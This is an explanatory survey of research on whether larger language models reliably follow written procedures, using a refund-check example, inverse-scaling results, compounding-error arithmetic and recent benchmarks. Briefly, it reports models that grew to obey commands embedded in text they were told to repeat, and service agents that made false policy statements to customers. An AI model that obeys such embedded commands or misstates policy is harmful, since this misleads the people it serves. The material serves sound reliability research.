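# Does a Larger Language Model Reliably Follow Written Reasoning Procedures?

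## What it means to follow a written reasoning protocol

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People often give a model a procedure written in ordinary language, such as a hospital's order of diagnostic checks or a shop's refund policy, and expect it to work through the steps in order and report in the required form. Larger models generally do this better than smaller ones, but whether size alone makes them reliable depends on what counts as following a procedure and how strictly one defines "reliably".

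### Basic terms

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by giving it sample answers to imitate or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

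A prompt is the text that a user or company gives to a trained model, and it does not change the model's parameters. The model therefore treats a procedure in a prompt as more text to continue from, and nothing guarantees that it will execute the procedure line by line, as a computer executes program code.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, which takes more computing power per answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

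### A refund check in five steps

A reasoning protocol is a procedure in ordinary language that tells a model which reasoning steps to take, in what order and in what form. A shop might use this one:

1. Copy the delivery date and the date of the refund request from the order record.
2. Count the days from delivery to request. The day of delivery is day 0.
3. If the count is 30 or less, look up whether the record marks the item as a final sale. If the count is above 30, look up whether the customer has reported a defect.
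4. Up to day 30, grant the refund unless the item was a final sale. After day 30, grant it only for a reported defect.
5. Answer in exactly four lines, headed Dates, Days, Check and Decision.

A customer received a lamp on 3 March and asks for a refund on 2 April. The lamp was not a final sale, and the customer has reported no defect. The correct count is 30 days, so the correct decision is a refund. Here are three possible outputs, all with the correct dates in the first line:

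| Output | Days | Check | Decision | Adherence | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Not a final sale | Refund | Yes | Right |
| B | 30 | Within the 30-day limit | Refund | No | Right |
| C | 31 | No defect reported | No refund | Yes | Wrong |

Output B has the four lines and the right decision, but its Check line only repeats the count, and no line mentions the final-sale mark. If the lamp had been a final sale, the same reasoning would have led the shop to pay money it did not owe. Output C includes both end dates in the count, gets 31, and then does exactly what the protocol prescribes for 31.

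Adherence means the model did what the protocol says, whether or not its final answer is right. Answer accuracy is the share of cases with a right final answer, however the model reached it. Two of the three outputs follow the protocol and two have the right answer, but only output A does both. Step accuracy is the share of individual steps the model carries out correctly, so this measure registers C's miscount.

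*ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It tested models on 23 kinds of simple manipulation of text and numbers, with the whole procedure in the prompt, and required them to write out every intermediate state. A response passes Sequential Match only if every state is correct, and passes Final Match if the last state is correct. Output C would fail both. The two scores rose and fell almost together, as expected when each state builds on the one before and an early error usually makes the final state wrong. In the refund check, by contrast, a model can skip the lookup in step 3 and still reach the right decision.

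Scoring adherence also takes a list of what the protocol requires in each case. On day 30, it requires the final-sale lookup but not the defect lookup. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list for each query. It drops the inactive branches, keeps the required order of steps, and then looks for evidence of each remaining obligation in the response or the run log. The model may use any wording and may merge adjacent steps. One of the paper's opening examples is a customer-service assistant that gives a reasonable refund answer without checking eligibility, which is the same failure as output B.

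To test how easily such failures escape notice, Singh and colleagues planted known faults, one at a time, in 200 clean runs of ten procedures. The faults included omitted steps, wrong branches and reversed orders. They then asked four language models to judge whether each case was faulty or clean. Judges that saw only the final output averaged 0.495 on this task. Judges with access to the log averaged 0.570, and even the strongest of them missed 29.0% of the faulty cases.

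Runs that reach the right outcome without following the procedure are also common in practice. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined simulated airline and retail service conversations, including refund requests, by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes contained a violation. This range doesn't directly estimate how often models skip steps, because GPT-5 did the judging and violations included false statements to the customer about policy as well as forbidden actions. Another evaluation, *One Step at a Time* (2026), separately reports correct answers as "ungrounded" when the model called fewer than half of the tools that the procedure required.

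For a shop, the difference between A and B may be small on any given day, but in regulated work it can decide whether the answer is usable. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) study medical protocols in *Answer Engineering* and point out that a plausible answer may be operationally invalid if a required check is missing.

### Four readings of "size guarantees adherence"

The claim that size guarantees adherence can mean at least four things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave another afloat.

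The never-worse reading is that a larger model never follows a written protocol less well than a smaller one. One sound comparison refutes this claim if the two models differ only in size and the larger one fails more often by a margin too wide for chance. Even if the claim is true, larger models could still be unreliable. A family of models whose adherence rises with size from 40% to 60% satisfies it, but even the largest would fail too often for a shop to trust it with refunds.

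The threshold reading is closer to what a buyer wants to know. It holds that models above some size follow the protocol at a stated rate, say 99.9%. Testing this requires specifying the size, the rate and the kind of protocol. With a 99.9% target, a model above the specified size refutes the claim if its failure rate is clearly over 0.1%. If no size is specified, a defender can always reply that the threshold is higher, so the evidence to look for is adherence that levels off below the target as models grow.

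On the vanishing-failure reading, the failure rate approaches zero as model size increases. This implies the threshold reading, because for any required success rate below 100%, some model size would meet it. It does not imply the never-worse reading, because the failure rate could rise over some range of sizes before falling again. Results from a finite set of models cannot establish what happens in the limit. A failure rate that levels off above zero would count against this reading, and so would a cause of failure that size does not affect, such as an instruction with two plausible meanings when the writer intended only one.

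How fast the failure rate falls as models grow matters as much as whether it falls. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. It would then approach zero, but getting from 5% to 0.1% would take between five and six halvings, which means a model more than 400,000 times as large.

The strongest reading, the impossibility reading, is that a large enough model cannot fail. A single failure refutes this for the model that failed, and the way language models work gives little reason to believe it of any model. They select each token by probability, and the standard final calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Training more parameters can make a wrong token very unlikely without ruling it out. Setting the software to always take the most probable token makes the output repeatable, but that token may still be wrong.

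Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia note that rule-based systems, by contrast, can guarantee that mandatory steps are present, but someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. That guarantee comes from the rules and does not depend on the size of any model used alongside them.

### Why size is hard to isolate

A researcher testing these readings would ideally use models that differ only in their number of parameters. Downloadable model families seldom meet that condition. Google's Gemma 3 models come in four sizes, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a different amount of pre-training data for each: 14 trillion tokens for the model with 27 billion parameters, 12 trillion for 12 billion, 4 trillion for 4 billion and 2 trillion for 1 billion. The largest model therefore differs from the smallest in having seven times as much training data, as well as more parameters. In the next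 generation, the kind of data also differs. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google included audio in pre-training only for three of the smaller models.

Post-training can differ even more. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers eight models with between 0.6 and 235 billion parameters. The two largest, with 32 and 235 billion, went through four stages of post-training, the last of which directly rewarded instruction following and correct format. The six smaller models learned by distillation, which means they trained on the outputs of one of the two largest. The Qwen team found that distillation improved the small models more than reinforcement learning did and used less compute.

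A gap in adherence between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models would therefore reflect differences in training as well as size. Training differences can exaggerate the effect of size, as when the larger Gemma 3 models benefit from extra data. They can also hide part of it, because distillation gives the smaller Qwen3 models some of their teacher models' skill.

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. The larger Qwen3 flagship uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at once. It is about 90 times as large as the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma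 4 model by total count, but a little over three times as large by active count. The choice of count can even change which model is larger. One Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token, so it is larger than its dense 14-billion-parameter sibling by total count and smaller by active count. "Size" normally means the total, but a comparison that includes mixture-of-experts models ought to give both figures.

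Many of the best-known models have no published size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size.

Researchers sometimes estimate the sizes of models whose developers haven't published them, then draw conclusions the estimates can't support. Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, gave 14 models 1,000 Python programming tasks with an average of seven requirements each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini met every requirement on 84.0% of the tasks, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o did so on 65.6%. *CIFE* puts o3-mini at about 3.8 billion parameters and GPT-4o at about 175 billion, and infers that reasoning ability can outweigh scale. It gives no source for either number, and OpenAI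 has published neither. The scores show that o3-mini met the requirements more often, but not that a small model beat a large one, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how far apart the two are in size, or even which is larger.

The same experiment contains a better comparison, between two models whose parameter counts are public. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, met every requirement on 63.8% of the tasks, while a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion did so on 58.6%. This result is enough to reject the claim that any larger model outperforms any smaller one. It does not refute the never-worse reading, because the two models come from different companies with different data and training, and Qwen3-8B was distilled from much larger models.

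### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment does not cause the suspected harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Other confidence levels need a more general formula, such as the one in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.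 At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

So 100 refund decisions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 1,000 with a rate as high as 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. Each of the 23 task types in the benchmark by Fujisawa and colleagues has 240 examples, so even a perfect score on one of them would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.25%. A large enough test can thus support the threshold reading for a specific model and kind of case, but no number of clean runs can establish that failure is impossible.

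The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Running the lamp case 3,000 times does not test how the model handles final sales or late requests. If the software always takes the most probable token, as in the experiments by Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, every repetition yields the same text and the 3,000 runs count as only one trial. Small errors also compound over the steps, so error-free runs on a five-step protocol do not show that the model will reliably follow one with fifty.

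The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. The strongest judge in the study by Singh and colleagues missed 29% of faulty runs. With a checker that misses that many, 3,000 runs without a detected failure support an upper limit of only about 0.14% on the failure rate, and supporting a limit of 0.1% takes more than 4,200 such runs.

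## Why larger models were expected to follow instructions, and early exceptions

By 2022 there was some evidence for each step of an argument that size alone would make models follow written procedures. As numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Larger models follow single instructions better than smaller ones.
2. A model that carries out single steps better will carry out long procedures reliably.
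3. The steps a model writes determine its answer, so better steps mean better answers.
4. Post-training preserves what a model gained from size.
5. Whatever failures remain shrink to nothing as models grow.

If all five hold, so does the vanishing-failure reading. Without the fifth, the argument supports only the weaker claim that larger models do better.

### The case for each premise

The claim about single instructions grew out of scaling laws. Researchers had found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls predictably as parameters, training data and training compute increase. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) summarises these findings and adds that lower loss had brought better performance on a wide variety of tasks. Following an instruction looked like another such task. A model that predicts text well should predict French after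 a request for a French translation, and one that predicts better should get more of the request's details right.

A model that follows single instructions more reliably should also follow whole procedures more reliably, partly because making fewer errors per step leads to more runs without any errors. There was also experimental support. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each maths question, with the intermediate steps written out, for the models to imitate. These examples show a way of working but, unlike a reasoning protocol, do not prescribe it.

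Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. At the time, it looked as if greater size had made models capable of multi-step work, though other researchers later argued that sudden gains of this kind partly reflect strict scoring. Wei and colleagues also examined the errors of a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and found that the 540-billion-parameter version fixed a large portion of those in which the smaller model had misunderstood the question or left out a step.

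The same experiments provided the best early evidence that written steps determine answers. The benefit disappeared when the models wrote their steps after the answer. It also disappeared when they wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit. Wei and colleagues then read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was sound in 48 and that the other two were right by coincidence. These results are good evidence that writing steps first helps on average, but they don't show whether any particular answer depends on the steps before it.

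The evidence suggested that post-training increased the advantage of large models. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a model called FLAN on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions and tested it on other kinds of task. This instruction tuning substantially improved the 68- and 137-billion-parameter versions but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Learning the training tasks may have used all of a small model's capacity while leaving a large model enough to learn to follow instructions in general. Most of FLAN's instructions were a single sentence long, so the result is only limited evidence about how models follow a protocol with branches and a required form.

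Later projects, such as Google's Flan-PaLM, extended instruction tuning to more tasks and models. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) summarizes this work as showing that model size, task diversity and training data design all affect the results of instruction tuning.

The premise that failures shrink to nothing relies on scaling laws. Loss falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size cuts it by the same proportion, and researchers had seen this pattern hold over many orders of magnitude. If the rate of failed instructions followed the same pattern, it too would approach zero. But scaling laws describe average loss on ordinary text. Unusual instructions make up a tiny share of that text, so a model can greatly improve its average while still handling them badly.

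### A small model that people preferred

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made one of the first prominent challenges to this expectation in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They open by stating that greater size does not in itself lead a model to do what its user wants. They reason that pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

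"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank model outputs, then used both to train three sizes of GPT-3. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs in about 85% of comparisons.

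People may prefer an answer that skips a step, so their preferences don't measure adherence, but Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. The main comparison shows that training can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, but not that size is useless. A defender of the five premises can accept this result and ask for a model that is both large and well trained. Models that get worse with size even after instruction tuning are harder to reconcile with the premises.

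### Instructions that go against habit

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) reversed the instructions for nine standard tasks, so that they asked for an incorrect answer instead of the correct one. As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it did better with the original instructions and worse with the reversed ones. Meta's OPT models followed the same pattern.

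The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size, as one would expect if the models ignored the reversal. A model that ignores it will score lower on the reversed task the more right answers it knows, because that task asks for wrong ones. So none of the models followed the reversal, and the larger ones scored lower because they knew the answers better, not because they had lost an ability that the smaller ones had.

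The instruction-tuned models T0 and InstructGPT also got worse with size on the reversed prompts. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the questions beat the best method by about 31 points, averaged over both wordings. Instruction tuning did help on other tests of negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was mostly no better than a model with 125 million, while InstructGPT did better on most of the classification tasks. The paper concludes that instruction tuning mattered much more than size.

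McKenzie and colleagues went looking for more cases. They ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which models do worse as they grow, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. Three of the winning tasks set an instruction against familiar text:

- Memo Trap asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model must choose between "heavy" and "fonder".
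- Redefine tells the model to treat π as 462 and then asks for its first digit.
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake.

On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with scale, and GPT-4 scored below chance. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training and therefore less on the prompt. On Resisting Correction, two families given extra training to be helpful declined even more with scale, which counts against the premise that post-training preserves the gains from size.

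The contest's entrants set out to find failures, so the number of winning tasks doesn't indicate how common such failures are. Also, most of the models had only been pre-trained, which makes it less surprising that they continued a famous quotation with its usual wording.

*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested only instruction-tuned models and varied how far the instruction departed from the usual labels. The models classified short texts, for example film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and the instruction specified which word to output for each class, a mapping called a verbalizer. For a favourable review, a natural instruction asked for "positive", a neutral one for an irrelevant word such as "foo" or "lake", and an unnatural one for "negative". The underlying task never changed, so any difference in accuracy came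 from the instruction.

Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral words, and the strongest OpenAI models scored almost equally well with both. This supports the first premise, because nothing in pre-training links a good review to the word "lake". With unnatural words, accuracy fell and then rose with size in the Flan-T5 family, and fell with size in the OPT-IML family. Both families stayed well below the 50% that guessing would give. OpenAI's models improved, but GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower with unnatural words than with natural ones, a wider gap than the 11.8 points for the weaker ChatGPT. These trends are rough, because Li and colleagues had only two sizes of OPT-IML to compare and did not know how large GPT-4 was.

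Programming offers a cleaner test, because a program's meaning is not open to interpretation. In Python, one line can swap the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` prints and `print` measures length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put such a line at the top of 1,000 real functions. They then compared the probability each model assigned to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a corrected version.

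Every model in the main experiment preferred the wrong code every time, so the effect of size showed only in how strongly they preferred it. That preference grew with size in the OPT and GPT-3 families, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, but stayed mostly flat in the CodeGen family, which was trained on code. In a separate multiple-choice version, Anthropic's early Claude models picked the correct program in 10% to 18% of cases, with the larger model ahead, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in less than 4%. The trend thus depended on the kind of training data, and larger models do not necessarily do worse on this task.

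### Trends that turn upward again

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave defenders of scale a good reply to the contest results. It tested the 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with up to about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed worse performance as model size increased. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

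Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, such as completing the famous quotation, so they consistently give the wrong answer. The largest models can tell the two tasks apart. If this is right, performance that declines as models get larger should improve again at still larger sizes.

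The recovery was often modest. Wei and colleagues note that the largest model frequently did no better than the smallest, and that the best result on some tasks was near chance. On Memo Trap, PaLM's performance recovered only slightly and remained below chance. Performance kept getting worse on four tasks, including Redefine.

Changing the prompt improved performance more reliably than adding parameters. On the four tasks where larger models still did worse, adding one solved example to the prompt made the relationship between model size and performance flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed its reasoning, PaLM models of every size came close to a perfect score on a logic task where large models had often failed completely. However, someone had to write the examples by hand for each task, which limits this approach when a business needs a model to handle unusual cases it can't foresee.

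Performance can also improve with size and then decline. In another prize-winning task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. As models grew, they got better at this and then worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the embedded commands too. Both declines and improvements among small models are therefore weak evidence about large ones. The premise that failures shrink to nothing assumes that improvement continues beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

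### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the reversed prompts of 2022 gives a much better picture of size. Farajidizaji and Raina tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on three requests: choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the right answer to a sum. They scored a failure when a model that could answer correctly under the ordinary instruction gave the same correct answer under the unusual one. These are the failure rates on three of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction:

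| Parameters | Choose an incorrect option (ARC-Challenge) | Report the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Return twice the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.75% | 93.57% | 60.69% |
| 2 billion | 92.06% | 84.14% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 36.06% | 36.83% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 20.06% | 49.92% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 0.53% | 8.63% | 17.73% |

The smallest models ignored most of the unusual instructions, whereas the largest almost always avoided the correct option when asked to. Greater size accounted for much of the improvement here, although in 2022 it had seemed to make models worse at handling reversed prompts. Even so, a failure rate of 0.53% is about five times the 0.1% that a 99.9% target allows.

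The last column also gives the strongest evidence in this literature against the reading that a larger model is never worse, though it is not conclusive. The 27-billion-parameter model returned the original answer instead of doubling it on about 31 of the 180 problems, against about 8 for the 9-billion-parameter model, although it was much better at the arithmetic. However, the larger model's failure rate varied considerably with the wording, and it was lower than the smaller model's on one of the two other arithmetic datasets. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the models as sharing an architecture and a post-training recipe and differing mainly in size, which was not true of the Qwen3 family.

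*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text also mostly improve in overall accuracy as they get larger, but get worse on some subtasks. These declines appeared in all four model families tested, and in three of them they made up between 3% and 4% of the eligible comparisons. Some may be noise, because on the larger subtasks a drop of less than half a percentage point could count as a decline.

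The Qwen3.5 experiments had a further restriction: the models answered directly, with their reasoning mode switched off. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) compares models with and without it on 1,012 instructions that go against common training habits, such as writing code without comments, giving deliberately wrong answers or offering advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English half, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.66 out of 100. Four Qwen3 models allow a comparison of size with reasoning:

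| Qwen3 model (total parameters) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 30.43 | 49.21 |
| 235 billion | 40.28 | 54.22 |

Increasing the parameter count nearly eightfold added 5 to 10 points, while reasoning added 14 to 19. The smaller model with reasoning beat the larger one without it, so choosing between those two by parameter count alone would have meant picking the worse model.

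Longer reasoning also seems to have made the older exceptions less pronounced. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the prize-winning tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose as the models reasoned for longer. The experiment varied reasoning length but not model size, so it cannot show how extra parameters would have affected accuracy.

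Reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar solution that no longer applies. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution was wrong. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model produced reasoning that this was too trivial to be the intended meaning, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

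To separate such overrides from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues counted only the attempts in which a model had correctly understood the altered condition. Among these attempts, on altered problems from one competition, a Qwen model without long reasoning was right 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the reasoning model QwQ. The margins of error overlap, but a second set of problems showed a gap in the same direction. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap. *Absurd World* (2026) also finds failures on small, fully specified tasks when the stated rules contradict what models have learned to expect. A model could fail in the same way on a refund policy with an unusual exception, reading the exception correctly but still applying the rule that most shops use.

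## How small errors add up over a long procedure

How reliably a model carries out a long procedure depends on how accurate the steps are, how many there are and whether errors at different steps are connected. The argument for larger models therefore holds only if their improvement on single steps is enough to make the whole procedure reliable.

### The chance of an error-free run

Suppose a model has the same probability p of carrying out each step correctly, its errors are independent of one another, and it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

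Horizon length is the number of steps a model can carry out before this chance falls below a chosen level, s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking the logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon length is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Rounded to whole steps, the formula gives these horizons:

| Step accuracy (p) | 50% chance of an error-free run | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
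| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Both optimists and pessimists have used this reasoning. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion.

The table also gives some reason for hope, because small gains in step accuracy greatly extend the 50% horizon when p is close to 1. The horizon is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138, whereas raising it from 90% to 90.5% adds less than one step. A model needs 98.9% step accuracy for a horizon of 64 steps, 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256. Its gains on a test of single steps would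 therefore shrink even as the length of task it could finish kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could help explain a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months, although it measures length by how long the task takes a person, not by the number of steps.

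As a model's step accuracy improves, it can finish a long procedure some of the time well before it can do so reliably. A model with 99.9% step accuracy has an even chance of finishing 693 steps without error, but it has a 99% chance of finishing only 10. The ratio between these two lengths is about 69 to 1 at any step accuracy. If the shop wants its five-step refund check completed without error 99.9% of the time, the model can make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps. For a fifty-step procedure, the same target allows only about one in 50,000.

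All three assumptions can fail. If accuracy varies between steps, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the steps' accuracies, each measured on runs with no earlier error. One hard step can then cause most of the failures. If a model counts the days correctly only 95% of the time but gets each of the other four refund steps right 99.99% of the time, it completes the check correctly about 95% of the time. Improving the other four steps will hardly help.

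Errors may also cluster in certain runs. A model that made no errors in nine runs out of ten but got 10% of the steps wrong in the other would have an average step accuracy of 99%. About 90% of its 69-step runs would be error-free, while the formula predicts 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of models that carry out long tasks with software tools, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

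*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after researchers plant an error in their chain of thought, so the assumption that a model never corrects its errors is too pessimistic for them.

### Sudden gains under strict scoring

The formula also helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, as the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting did at around 100 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

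*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* uses a scaling law in which the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If all k tokens of an answer must be correct, the score is roughly this probability raised to the power k. For a 20-token answer, three models with per-token accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% would score about 1%, 12% and 82%. On a graph, the ability would seem to appear suddenly between the second and third models, although per-token accuracy rose by only nine percentage points.

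Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size. It improved smoothly when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. Larger test sets also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, were right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. They also analyzed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

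Strict scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made the idea popular, rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part with simulations showing that two such measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply when the error rate changes only slightly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic, because a wrong sum that looks like the right one gets most of the credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some cases, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages.

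The strict score is the right measure for someone who needs every step of a protocol done correctly. For that person, a rise from 12% to 82% is a real gain, even if the model has learned no new kind of skill. The step score is better for forecasting because it shows improvement before any complete run succeeds. A steep rise in the strict score is not evidence that the remaining errors will soon disappear, since a model with 99% accuracy per step still fails 18% of 20-step runs.

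### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They put a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words in the prompt, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn (one message and one reply), the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total, and report only the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

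Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all without written reasoning. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. In each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still free of errors by turn 15.

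If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, the share of its runs with no errors would take about 69 turns to fall to 50%. This model fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn in runs that were still correct. Since its first turn was nearly perfect, the model must have become less accurate as the run went on.

The models remained nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers they had just received. When they received numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up each number. Most of the difficulty thus came from keeping track of the total while doing something else. In the refund check, the model similarly has to remember the day count while it looks up whether the item was a final sale.

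Some failures were formatting errors. Qwen3-8B often wrote its working inside the answer tags, for example "39 + 51 = 90", although the instructions allowed only the total. Sinha and colleagues counted these replies as errors, so the measure of correct runs in this experiment also reflects some failures to follow instructions.

Training also differed between model sizes in both families, so the exact contribution of size is uncertain. But the results support the claim that larger models carry out longer procedures. The general trend appeared in both families, and also when the models wrote out their reasoning and handled ten words per turn. In Qwen3, the improvement from 8 to 14 billion parameters was between two models that both learned by distillation.

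### Planting errors in the history

As a conversation gets longer, the model has more text to read, and that text may contain more of its own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly at that turn, so an answer could count as correct even if the previous total was wrong.

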